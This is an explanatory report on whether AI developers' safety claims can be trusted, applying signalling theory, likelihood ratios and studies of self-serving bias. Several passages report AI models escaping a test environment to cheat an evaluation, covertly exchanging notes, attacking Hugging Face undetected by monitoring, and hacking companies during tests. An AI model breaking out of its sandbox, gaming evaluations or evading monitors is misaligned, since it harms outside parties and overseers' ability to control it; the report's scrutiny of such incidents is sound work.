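# How far AI developers' public safety claims can be trusted, and which evidence is costly to fake

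## What developers claim about safety, and why outsiders cannot easily check it

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. These general-purpose systems write text and code, answer questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Some of the companies' leaders warn that the models could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and that more capable ones might escape human control. To tell the public what they are doing about these risks, the developers publish test results, describe their safeguards, promise to slow down under certain conditions and say that safety comes first.

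Legislators, customers, investors and job applicants rely on developers' public safety claims, and developers gain when people believe them. Yet most of the facts needed to check a claim are inside the company that makes it. Many of these claims are also close to what economists call cheap talk, statements that are as easy to make when false as when true. Outsiders therefore need evidence that a careless company could not produce as easily as a careful one.

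### Four kinds of safety claim

Safety claims fall into four kinds, which differ in what an outsider would have to see in order to check them.

Developers usually publish claims about test results in a document released with a new model, such as a "system card" or "risk report". Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, says that AI has not significantly accelerated AI research and development from end to end, though it has automated some parts. This matters for safety because people might not be able to check new models fast enough if AI greatly sped up their development. To check Google's finding, an outsider would need the company's internal records of how fast the research went and how much of it AI did.

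Claims about working practices concern what a developer's staff do from day to day. xAI, which Elon Musk founded, accepts that its most powerful model might help extremists make biological weapons. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, xAI claims to prevent this with filters that block dangerous answers and security that keeps extremists from stealing the model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind make the same argument. The companies used to say that their models lacked the dangerous ability altogether, and outsiders could at least try to test that claim on the public product. It is much harder for outsiders to test whether a company's security would stop a thief.

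No one can check a promise about future conduct on the day a developer makes it. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The wait could lengthen over time. There is a record of whether developers have kept earlier promises, and auditors have examined some of it.

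The fourth kind of claim is about a company's priorities or motives. On the same day as Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They described a "core belief" that AI should increase human power and leave people in charge. They also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, than build it in a way that gives up human control. Rivals make similar claims. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic has tried "to prioritize caution over speed and prudence over profit". Outsiders cannot observe a company's motives directly and can only infer them from what it does.

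One document often mixes several kinds of claim, which readers have to separate. OpenAI's post also proposes that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards in place before each step up, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. This is a proposal to the industry that commits OpenAI to little until others agree, though readers could easily mistake it for a promise.

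### What the developer sees and the public does not

Outsiders can test only the models that a developer makes available. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up. The pause may well be prudent, but it also widens the gap between what Anthropic's staff can examine and what outsiders can.

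Developers use their newest models in-house, often to build the next ones. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, drew up a list of facts that developers ought to publish about this use, and the list doubles as a catalogue of what the public mostly does not know:

- which tasks the models do, and for how long they run without a human steering them
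- what share of the changes to the training process a human expert reviews
- what share of the company's computing goes to internal models
- which safeguards apply inside the company, and how staff have tried to break them
- how many employees have access, and how senior they are

One exception is Anthropic, which published detailed test scores for its Mythos model before releasing it and reported that its staff felt on average four times as productive with it. The law helps a little. California's SB 53, a state law on advanced AI, requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the European Union's code of practice asks them to describe how they have used a model. But Charnock and colleagues point out that neither text specifies what information about internal use a developer should disclose or make public.

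Developers also choose which test results to publish. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists three things that developers know and outsiders don't: the training data, the safety problems that arose during development, and the model's performance on internal tests. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), developers rarely disclose the exact conditions of a test, or whether they softened or withheld bad findings. Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei has conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

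Outsiders could learn a good deal about a developer's priorities from its staffing and computing budgets. But a company that announces a large safety effort can choose what counts as safety work, and outsiders cannot check the announcement against its payroll or computing schedule. Brundage and colleagues, who argue for independent audits of developers, would give auditors access to computing allocations, governance records and staff interviews, none of which an ordinary reader can get.

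In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The attack came from OpenAI models that had broken out of a test environment to cheat on one of OpenAI's evaluations. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the models had been exchanging notes for months. Anthropic's Claude models hacked three companies during Anthropic's own tests. A commentary in Fortune (2026) credited both developers with disclosing such incidents, but noted that nobody, including the developers, had detected them when they happened and that nothing guarantees disclosure of the next one.

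Developers have legitimate reasons for much of their secrecy, but a developer with something to hide can give the same reasons. Publishing training data can give away intellectual property and weaken security. A company that reveals how it divides its computing power shows competitors its research strategy and may push them to speed up. Details of how a model could help someone make a pathogen are clearly better left unpublished.

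Some developers also tell the public more than others. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a set of grades from outside reviewers, Anthropic ranked first overall, partly for its relative transparency, and OpenAI led on risk assessment. xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) described falling transparency across the industry and reported on a study that found AI companies withholding key information.

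### Why a true claim and a false one can read alike

Suppose two companies each announce that they have tested a new model for biological-weapons risk and found the risk acceptable. The first hired specialists who spent weeks trying to get the most dangerous answers out of the model. The second spent an afternoon running a set of exam questions and stopped at the first reassuring score. Their announcements could be identical. Brundage and colleagues write that a responsible developer pays more for safety, while less cautious ones "can make similar claims at lower expense".

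Longer documents would help if they included the companies' reasoning, but often they have not. A 2025 critique, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, examined the test reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The companies usually did not explain why their results, which often looked strong, meant that the models were safe. They also did too little to bring out what the models could do, and shared too little for outsiders to tell how much this mattered. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, makes the broader complaint that claims about losing control of AI are too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove.

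A safety claim can also be true of one system while readers apply it to another. Anthropic runs safety monitoring on the public versions of Claude, and could truthfully have said so throughout the summer of 2026. But Anthropic said in July that the Claude models that hacked three companies were running without it. OpenAI likewise said that its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. According to Gioino, Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that the tests companies publish before releasing a model may not represent how they have actually used it.

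Even an outsider who reads the full record of a test has to trust where it came from. Tang (2026) writes in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* that no outsider can confirm that the tested system is the one in use or that the transcript is complete. Volkswagen exploited a similar gap by fitting diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust only during the test. Miles Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, cites that scandal as a sign of how hard verification is, even for a much narrower technology than AI.

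### How far a statement should change a reader's mind

The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example below assumes that every developer is either careful, and does what its safety claims say, or careless, and does not. All the percentages are invented.

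Suppose there are 200 developers, 100 careful and 100 careless, and that 95% of the careful ones and 90% of the careless ones would say "safety is our priority". Of the 185 developers that say it, 95 are careful, so hearing the claim raises the chance that a developer is careful only from 50% to about 51%. Now suppose that 60% of careful developers and 15% of careless ones would produce some other kind of evidence. Of the 75 developers that produce it, 60 are careful, so seeing this evidence raises the chance from 50% to 80%.

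The same calculation works for any starting point if the reader uses odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The ratio is 95/90, or about 1.06, for the slogan and 60/15, or 4, for the second piece of evidence. A suspicious reader who starts at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, ends at even odds after seeing the second piece. Two people who agree on the strength of the evidence can therefore still disagree about the company if they started with different probabilities.

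| What the reader observes (invented figures) | Careful developers | Careless developers | Likelihood ratio | Reader at 50% moves to | Reader at 20% moves to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company says "safety is our priority" | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% | 21% |
| Company does not say it | 5% | 10% | 0.5 | 33% | 11% |
| Company produces the second kind of evidence | 60% | 15% | 4 | 80% | 50% |
| Company does not produce it | 40% | 85% | 0.47 | 32% | 11% |

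Nearly every company uses the slogan, probably because leaving it out would lose them some trust, even though saying it earns almost none (second row). A missing item does not prove that a developer is careless, since 40% of careful developers do not produce the item in the last row either.

Ten executives repeating a company line that safety is the priority give little more evidence than one. A reader who multiplies the odds by 1.06 for each of their statements would wrongly raise an estimate of 50% to about 63%, because the multiplication is valid only when each statement adds evidence independent of the others.

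Nobody knows the real percentages, and developers are careful about some things and careless about others, so it makes more sense to ask about one claim at a time than about a company's character. People naturally ask whether a careful company would do what this one has done, but they tend to forget the second percentage, which is the share of careless companies that would do it too.

### Sincerity, accuracy and conduct

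People arguing about whether to trust a developer often treat three separate questions as one: whether the speaker is sincere, whether the speaker is right, and whether the company will act on what the speaker says.

Uljan Sharka, who runs the European AI company Domyn, accused OpenAI and Anthropic of lying about the dangers of AI in an interview that VandeHei (2026) published as *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety*. Sharka argues that the technology has reached a plateau, that the companies train the frightening behaviour into their models, and that the alarm props up their valuations before they sell shares to the public. He sells a competing product, so his charge should be treated with some caution. And if AI had reached a plateau, the two companies would be mistaken, but they would be lying only if they knew it. OpenAI and Anthropic answer that their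 fears are real and come from private tests and from models Sharka has never seen, but no outsider can examine that evidence.

A sincere developer can easily be wrong. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023), a paper that argues for outside scrutiny, separates this problem from dishonesty. Developers might misrepresent what they know, but even earnest ones are unlikely to find all the important flaws, because a model can behave in a vast number of ways and its inner workings are hard to understand. For example, OpenAI's monitoring failed to flag what its agents were doing in the Hugging Face incident. If an engineer had said in June that the monitoring would catch such behaviour, that engineer might have been sincere. Brundage and colleagues make the same distinction in their four-level scale of audits, where only the highest level would let an auditor rule out serious deception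 by the company. In January 2026 they judged the top two levels not yet feasible.

Promises about conduct raise a further difficulty, because the person who makes a promise may not be the one who decides whether to keep it. Amodei may fully intend the 14-day wait, though two weeks may or may not be long enough to catch anything. But when a strong new model is ready and a rival is close behind, a different executive could make the decision, or investors could put pressure on whoever does. Miles Brundage's standard is that if a developer's plans change for the worse, outsiders should see signs of it early enough to act. To meet that standard for the 14-day wait, somebody outside Anthropic would have to know when each model was ready and when staff first used it to improve the next one. *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* (Neely, 2026) reports that six METR employees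 now have access close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams, so they might be able to find out.

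## When a signal separates careful developers from careless ones

The second piece of evidence in the example above was useful only because careful developers produced it four times as often as careless ones. Since the 1970s, economists have studied what could cause such a gap, starting with job applicants. Political scientists later used their ideas to explain how governments convince one another that they mean what they say.

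### Why the cost has to differ

An employer usually can't tell before hiring how good a worker is. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, showed that education can sort good workers from poor ones even if it teaches them nothing useful for the job, provided that poor workers find it harder and so more costly. In Spence's numerical example, a good worker is worth 2 to the employer and a poor one 1, and a unit of education costs the good worker 0.5 and the poor one 1. If the employer pays 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else, a good worker who studies ends up with 1.25, which is more than the 1 they would get without studying. A poor worker who studied would end up with only 0.5. So only good workers study, and the employer pays each worker what they are worth.

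The same reasoning applies if we replace the workers with two AI developers, one careful and one careless. Suppose outsiders trust any company that holds a finished model back for a long time before releasing it, and that this trust is worth $2 billion to either developer (all the figures here are invented). The delay costs the careful developer only $1 billion, because it needed most of that time for testing anyway. It costs the careless developer $3 billion, because it has no use for the extra months and loses sales while it waits. Delaying would therefore gain the careful developer $1 billion but lose the careless one $1 billion, so the careless one releases at once and outsiders can tell the two apart.

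If the delay costs both developers 1, both delay, and a reader can't tell which one is careful. Raising the cost to 3 for both doesn't help, because then neither delays. The information comes from the difference between the two costs, so a reader who knows only that a company paid a lot for something learns very little about how careful it is.

| Value of outsiders' trust | Cost of delay to careful developer | Cost of delay to careless developer | Who delays | What outsiders learn |
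|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Only the careful one | Which is which |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | Both | Nothing |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | Neither | Nothing |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | Neither | Nothing |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | Both | Nothing |

The delay separates the two developers only if the value of trust lies between their costs, as the last two rows show. If trust becomes worth 4, perhaps because the developers are about to sell shares to the public, the careless one finds the delay worthwhile too. An act that is good evidence in a quiet year can therefore be poor evidence just before a share sale.

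Uninformative signals can also last for a long time. Spence showed that once every applicant has a diploma, an applicant without one would look worse than the rest, so everyone keeps getting one. System cards could end up the same way, with developers publishing them because stopping would look bad, even if the cards no longer helped anyone tell careful developers from careless ones.

The job market in Spence's model differs from the AI industry in two ways. His employer discovers after hiring how good each worker is and corrects any mistaken beliefs, but the public may not discover for years whether a developer was careful, because a careless one can go a long time without an accident. Spence also excluded people who return to the market often enough to have a reputation to protect. The leading AI developers do return, with every new model, so a lie can hurt them later, but only if somebody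 finds out.

AI may be shrinking some of the cost differences. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) models people who prove their ability by producing a piece of work. If AI saves less able people more effort than it saves more able ones, both groups can end up producing the same work. The same could easily happen with risk reports, because a company that once needed a team of specialists to write two hundred plausible pages about biological weapons can now have a model draft them.

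### What costless statements can still reveal

Cheap talk is sometimes informative, because a developer's interests and the public's are not completely opposed. An accident would hurt both.

Suppose the risk from a new model could be anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and only the developer knows the figure. The public wants precautions that match the risk, so 60 for a risk of 60. The developer wants precautions 10 points lower. It can't credibly announce an exact number, because if the public took its number at face value, a developer with a risk of 60 would say 50. The public would learn to add 10, and the developer would then say 40.

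A vaguer statement can be credible. Suppose the developer says only "low" for a risk below 70 or "high" for a risk above it. When the public hears "low", it takes precautions of 35, the middle of the range from 0 to 70. When it hears "high", it takes precautions of 85. A developer with a risk of 80 wants precautions of 70, which is closer to 85 than to 35, so it truthfully says "high". A developer with a risk of 65 wants 55, which is closer to 35, so it truthfully says "low". The public can believe both statements, even though the developer gives up nothing to make them, because a developer that falsely said "low" would get fewer precautions than it wants for itself.

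Crawford and Sobel (1982) proved in *Strategic Information Transmission* that the speaker in this kind of communication always reveals only which range the truth lies in. They also showed, under some further assumptions, that the listener learns more when the two sides want more similar things. In the example, a disagreement of 10 points allows at most two messages. If the developer wanted precautions 25 points lower than the public did, even "low" and "high" would carry no information, and the public should ignore both.

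The example also suggests that alarming statements are more informative than reassuring ones when the developer wants to play the risk down, because "high" narrows the risk to a 30-point range and "low" only to a 70-point range. Critics such as Uljan Sharka think that AI companies gain by playing the risk up. If they are right, reassuring statements deserve more attention. A reader has to decide whether a speaker wants to play the risk up or down before judging statements the speaker loses nothing by making, and the same company may want to do one with investors and the other with a regulator.

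### When silence is bad news

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the speaker can say anything. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate 1981 papers, considered a speaker who can withhold information but cannot falsify it. Under that assumption, readers should take silence as bad news.

Suppose five developers' models scored 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a safety test, where 5 is best. Each developer can publish its score or keep quiet. If all keep quiet, the public assumes each model scored the average, 3. This underrates the models that scored 4 and 5, so their developers publish. The public now knows that the remaining models average 2, so the developer with 3 publishes. That leaves an average of 1.5, so the developer with 2 publishes too. Only the developer with the lowest score is still silent, and everyone can work out what that score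 is.

The argument depends on several conditions, and most of them don't hold for AI developers. If they all did, outsiders could assume the worst about anything a developer left out, and would hardly need inspectors.

The public has to be able to trust a published score, but outsiders often can't confirm where one came from. The public also has to know that a score exists. A company that ran a test and buried the result looks the same as one that never ran it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a partial remedy for reviews by outside evaluators. The contract could let a developer block publication of the findings but still require it to disclose the review's purpose and dates. Readers would then know that findings existed, but not what they were.

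The argument also holds only if publishing has almost no downside, so that a developer with a good result has no reason to withhold it. Brundage notes that security, privacy and trade secrets can give even a careful developer such a reason.

Competition can also lead a developer to withhold a true warning. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has found solid evidence of a dangerous ability in its own AI system. A public warning would help defenders prepare, which protects the laboratory too, but a rival may conclude that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research. In an invented example, a warning is worth 3 to the laboratory after the effort of preparing it, and the rival speeds up half the time. If a laboratory with a small lead loses 4 when the rival speeds up, it loses 2 on average, so warning leaves it 1 better off. If a laboratory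 with a large lead loses 10, it loses 5 on average, so warning leaves it 2 worse off. In Ding's model, the most advanced laboratories therefore withhold true findings more often than others. A developer's silence could mean that it found nothing, or that it found a danger and is protecting a valuable lead.

Some silences should still count against a developer. A company has a good excuse for not publishing the details of a pathogen test, but a much weaker one for not saying whether it ran the test, since a plain yes would reveal almost nothing.

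### Why rivals may ignore a true warning

A developer that does warn of a danger may find that nobody acts. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) describes two competing AI laboratories, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each has to decide whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence. A laboratory could exaggerate a danger to make its rival slow down, so a rival that suspects exaggeration ignores even a true warning. A laboratory makes this worse if it discloses only the evidence that makes the danger look most severe. Both laboratories also fear losing their place in the race, so they require too high a level of risk before acting on their own evidence. As a result, even compelling warnings fail to bring about joint action.

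According to the paper, a warning is most credible when the rival can almost verify the evidence for itself. If a competing laboratory with its own models and specialists must be nearly able to repeat the finding before believing it, a legislator or journalist is unlikely to be able to judge the same warning from a press release.

By contrast, the rival Ding describes accepts that the danger is real, because the evidence is verified, but may speed up anyway. Ding's example is Anthropic's announcement on 7 April 2026 that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic restricted access to the model and started Project Glasswing to help defenders patch the affected systems. OpenAI's chief executive later called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding notes that public records cannot establish whether the announcement changed OpenAI's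 release schedule.

In this model, rewarding developers for publishing warnings produces more warnings over a wide range of cases, but it also makes the rival more likely to speed up after each one. Adding a confidential channel alongside public warnings can sharply reduce how often a public warning leads the rival to speed up. But outsiders would then see fewer of the warnings and have less to judge the developer by.

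### Four ways to pay for credibility

Promises need separate treatment because when a developer makes one, there is no hidden fact to reveal yet. Governments have the same difficulty when they threaten war or promise to defend an ally. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make such commitments more credible. They can tie their hands, for instance by making a public threat that will embarrass them at home if they back down. Or they can sink costs by paying for something up front, such as mobilising troops, which costs money whether or not a war follows.

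In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely. But Fearon was puzzled that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model does not seem to operate in every real case. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, offered part of an answer. Mobilising troops sinks costs and also ties leaders' hands, because it improves their chance of winning. In a model that allows for both effects, leaders can bluff, so even an expensive gesture does not prove that a leader will follow through.

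*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) adds two mechanisms to Fearon's pair. A signaller can incur a cost now or later, and that cost may or may not depend on whether the signaller keeps its word, which gives four combinations. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief for policymakers from CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, applies all four to AI. The examples below come from the brief, and this report adds the last column.

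| Mechanism | When the developer pays | Does the bill depend on keeping its word? | AI example | How a careless developer might copy it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models | Promise, and count on nobody checking |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Building test facilities | Build them and ignore the results |
| Instalment costs | Later, often over years | No | Continuing verification of AI systems | Pay until public attention fades |
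| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, it recovers some of the money by keeping its word | Investing in models whose workings people can interpret | Choose research that improves the product anyway |

Reducible costs are the least familiar of the four. A developer that pays to make its models easier to interpret may get some of the money back later if it examines them, because examining them has become cheaper. A careless developer that never examines them gets nothing back, so it pays more in the end even though both spent the same amount at the start. Spence's argument requires this difference. Tied hands work in a similar way if somebody notices when a developer breaks its promise. Sunk and instalment costs are the same for both kinds of developer. The brief counted Anthropic's early decision to delay the release of Claude as an instalment cost.

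Quek also surveyed 1,707 American adults in December 2017. He told them that an imaginary country had threatened war over territory, and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. Participants rated how likely the country was to carry out the threat, from 0 to 6. When the cost was sunk, the average rating was 3.4 for a cost of 0, 3.0 for a cost of 2 and 4.3 for a cost of 10. The drop from 3.4 to 3.0 could easily be chance. The average rating was higher for a cost of 2 than for a cost of 0 only when the cost was reducible, at 4.0 against 3.1.

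The expensive threats impressed people even though Quek hadn't told them whether a bluffing country would find the cost harder to bear. Their reaction may be reasonable for a war, since a country that badly wants the territory has more reason to pay than one that is bluffing. It could mislead people about AI companies, because a careless developer may want the public's trust at least as badly as a careful one.

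### Where costly signals fail

Patell and Guest (2026) make that argument about governments in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. A restrained government and an aggressive one would both like to be trusted while they are still building the technology. But the aggressive one has more to gain, because trust gives it time to become powerful enough to dominate everyone else. It will therefore accept any sunk or instalment cost that the restrained government would accept.

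The argument applies less strongly to companies than to states, because every developer is still within reach of courts, customers and regulators. But a careless developer that expects enormous profits once it is ahead has good reason to spend heavily on looking careful until then.

Patell and Guest name two problems that affect every kind of costly signal. One, which they call the power shift problem, is that advanced AI could make a country so much richer and stronger that a penalty which looks severe today would hardly matter. The same could be true of a company. A $1 billion penalty for breaking a promise is serious for a firm that would gain $500 million by breaking it, but not for one that would gain $50 billion. The gain may also grow between when the firm makes the promise and when it decides whether to keep it.

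Signalling also faces the type shift problem. Standard signalling models assume that the sender's character stays the same, but governments change staff, and people change their minds, perhaps most of all when great power comes within reach. A developer can likewise replace its chief executive or board. An honest signal from the people who run a company today gives little information about the people who will run it in five years.

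A tied-hands signal also depends on an audience willing to punish a broken promise. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the country benefited. Customers might likewise forgive a developer that broke a safety promise and released a better product.

Patell and Guest consider reducible costs among the more promising options. A government could place assets in escrow with a third party and forfeit them if it broke its word. The penalty would not depend on anyone's outrage. But the deposit would have to be larger than the gain from cheating, which could be huge, and such arrangements have little precedent. They conclude that any one measure would probably be inadequate, but several together might be enough. They also note that the task is easier when the audience is unsure about the sender, since a government may only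 need to make its adversaries somewhat more confident. Most members of the public are unsure about AI developers, so modest signals can still shift their views somewhat.

### Four questions to ask of any evidence

These arguments suggest four questions about anything a developer offers as evidence of its care.

1. Can outsiders observe it? The argument that silence is bad news fails when nobody knows whether a result exists, and rivals ignore warnings they can't check. Even the delay in the first example would be hard to observe. Everyone sees the day a model comes out, but few people outside the company know the day it was ready.

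2. Would it cost a careless developer more? This is Spence's condition, and to answer it one has to work out the cheapest way for a careless company to produce the same thing. One must then compare that price with what the company would gain from being trusted. The estimate is a rough one, and CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments or from companies in other countries.

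3. Is it about safety and not sales? Spence observed that a signal can be informative about one kind of ability and not another. Spending on data centres, for example, is enormous and hard to fake, but what it shows is that a company expects to sell a great deal of AI. Some evidence points both ways. An April 2026 news report published by TPI Media Group said that the postponed release of Claude Mythos had met both alarm and scepticism, because awe at the technology is good for Anthropic's business and would make the company more attractive to investors if it went public.

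4. Is it hard to reverse? Both the power shift and the type shift problem arise because circumstances and people change after a signal is sent. A company can rewrite a policy in an afternoon, but it can't easily take back a published test result or recover a forfeited deposit. Patell and Guest describe an extreme case, the foreclosure guarantee, in which a government makes it impossible for itself to break its word. They think adversaries would find it extremely difficult to confirm that such a guarantee was real, so a signal that does very well on this question can do badly on the first.

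Which questions matter most depends on the claim. If a developer says that it ran a certain test last month, the first two matter most, and it makes little difference whether the developer could change its testing policy next year. For a promise about future models, the fourth may matter most. The second matters for every claim, because if a careless developer could produce the evidence as easily as a careful one, and has as much reason to, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 however much money the company spent.

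## Experiments and company records on why insiders judge their employer kindly

Employees who vouch for their company may not know the truth about it, because working there can change what they believe. Models of signalling usually assume instead that the sender knows the truth and chooses what to reveal. If employees' beliefs have changed in this way, a careless developer doesn't need to ask them to lie, because they will praise it sincerely at no expense beyond their salaries.

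Other employees have doubts but keep them private, perhaps because speaking up would cost them money or break a contract. Researchers have measured both sincere bias and this kind of silence outside the AI industry. They studied the bias mainly through experiments involving lawsuits, company valuations and debates, and the silence through company records and employees' online reviews.

### How taking a side changes what people believe

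People tend to think that whatever suits them is also fair. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes an early experiment in which participants heard that one person had earned $25 for seven hours' work, and had to say how much a person who worked ten hours should earn. Their average answer was $35.24 when they had supposedly worked the ten hours themselves, and $30.29 when the other person had.

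*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments on this self-serving bias, most of which use an invented lawsuit. A plaintiff sues a defendant for $100,000 after a motorcycle and a car collide. Both negotiators read the same 27 pages of evidence, and each knows the other has read them. Before negotiating, each guesses how much a judge who read the same file awarded, and earns money or course marks if the guess is close. Even so, plaintiffs' guesses were on average almost twice as high as defendants'.

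In *Creating Convergence*, 98 business students played this game in pairs. The judge had awarded $30,560. In the 26 pairs that negotiated in the usual way, plaintiffs expected about $21,800 more than defendants did, and nine pairs failed to settle. In the other 23 pairs, both students first wrote down the weaknesses of their own case. Their expectations differed by only about $4,700, and one pair failed to settle. With so few pairs, the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference between the groups is large.

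Just warning people about the bias doesn't seem to help. In an earlier experiment that Babcock and colleagues mention, participants who had heard about the bias expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

Listing weaknesses may not remove all of the bias either. Stark and Milyavsky tested 468 law students from twelve American law schools and found that it made their predictions less biased, but not their views of what a fair settlement would be. A developer who calls a risk "acceptable" is making at least partly a judgement about fairness, since other people will bear some of the risk.

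People seem to become biased as they take in the evidence. In a 1995 version of the lawsuit, some pairs learned their roles as plaintiff and defendant before they read the file, and others afterwards. The pairs who knew beforehand disagreed more and reached fewer settlements. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment and got broadly the same results, though the effects on judgements were about half as large.

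Uri Gneezy and co-authors reported a similar pattern in 2020 among 900 online workers who played financial advisers. Some learned before reviewing an investment that it would earn them a commission, and others learned this afterwards. According to *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021), learning beforehand raised by about 34 percentage points the share of advisers who believed that the client would prefer that investment. These advisers could look for its merits as they read, while the others had already formed a view when they learned of the commission. Nobody paid the advisers for accurate beliefs, though, so some may have been justifying their advice.

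Almost everyone who works for an AI developer is like the people who knew their side first, because they join the company before they read its test results. A specialist who didn't know which company had produced the results would be better placed to judge them, although it might be hard to hide which model they came from.

### Whether people believe their own favourable reports

An employee who praises the company in public might privately think something else, in which case a confidential survey or a quiet conversation would reveal it. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether people's private opinions differ from their public ones by asking them for a public opinion that served a client and then a private one that was supposed to be impartial.

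In the first experiment, 139 auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms considered five accounting problems to which the rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. The company's auditors also tended to put more favourable figures on the accounts, but chance could explain that difference.

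An effect of eight percentage points isn't huge, but it appeared even though nobody had actually hired these auditors and they never met the imaginary client. They also had unusual reasons to be careful. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed before starting was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

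The second experiment, with 112 members of the public, tested whether people believe what they say on a client's behalf. Participants worked in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All four read the same information about a company that was for sale. The agents first advised their clients on its value, then each wrote a private estimate for the researchers. The researchers asked the agents to be completely impartial and paid a $3 bonus for any estimate within $3 million of the value a panel of professors had set.

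The professors valued the company at $14 million. In private, sellers' agents put it at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. If the agents had known better and were only flattering their clients, the bonus should have brought the two figures together.

The agents realised that their role had affected their estimates, but they underestimated by how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, when their estimates averaged $4.2 million below the professors' figure. In a third experiment with the same design, 57% of agents bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the professors', but only 25% were correct.

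Moore and colleagues expected money to make the bias worse. Some agents earned a flat fee, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some could hope for further business from the client. The type of pay made no significant difference to their private estimates. In the third experiment, all agents got a flat fee, and whether they chatted with the client beforehand or never met made no significant difference. Having a side was enough to produce the bias. But each experiment had only 56 agents, divided among six groups, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay or friendship.

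Pay did affect what the agents told their clients. About half of those on a flat fee or a share of the outcome endorsed the client's valuation without changes. Only 17% of those hoping for more business did, but two-thirds of the revisions they suggested moved the price further in the client's favour. Similarly, an employee who disagrees with management isn't always asking for more caution, and might complain, for example, that the company's safety tests are too slow.

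These results fit what Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) proposed in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* after a series of American accounting scandals, that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. If this also happens at AI developers, a journalist's promise of anonymity will overcome an employee's fear of the company but not the employee's bias.

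### How large the bias is among experienced people

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to separate the effect of a job from the reasons people had for taking it. Lawyers who are too optimistic about their cases may have become so by arguing them, or may have taken the cases because they already believed in them. Competitive debating avoids this problem because the organisers assign sides at random.

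Schwardmann and colleagues surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. The debaters had 15 minutes to prepare and could not look anything up. Just before speaking, they estimated the probability that factual statements related to the debate were true. In a debate about free movement in the European Union, for instance, one statement was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area. The debaters also estimated how likely their side was to win in the other rooms, where others debated the same motion. Accurate answers improved their chance of a cash prize.

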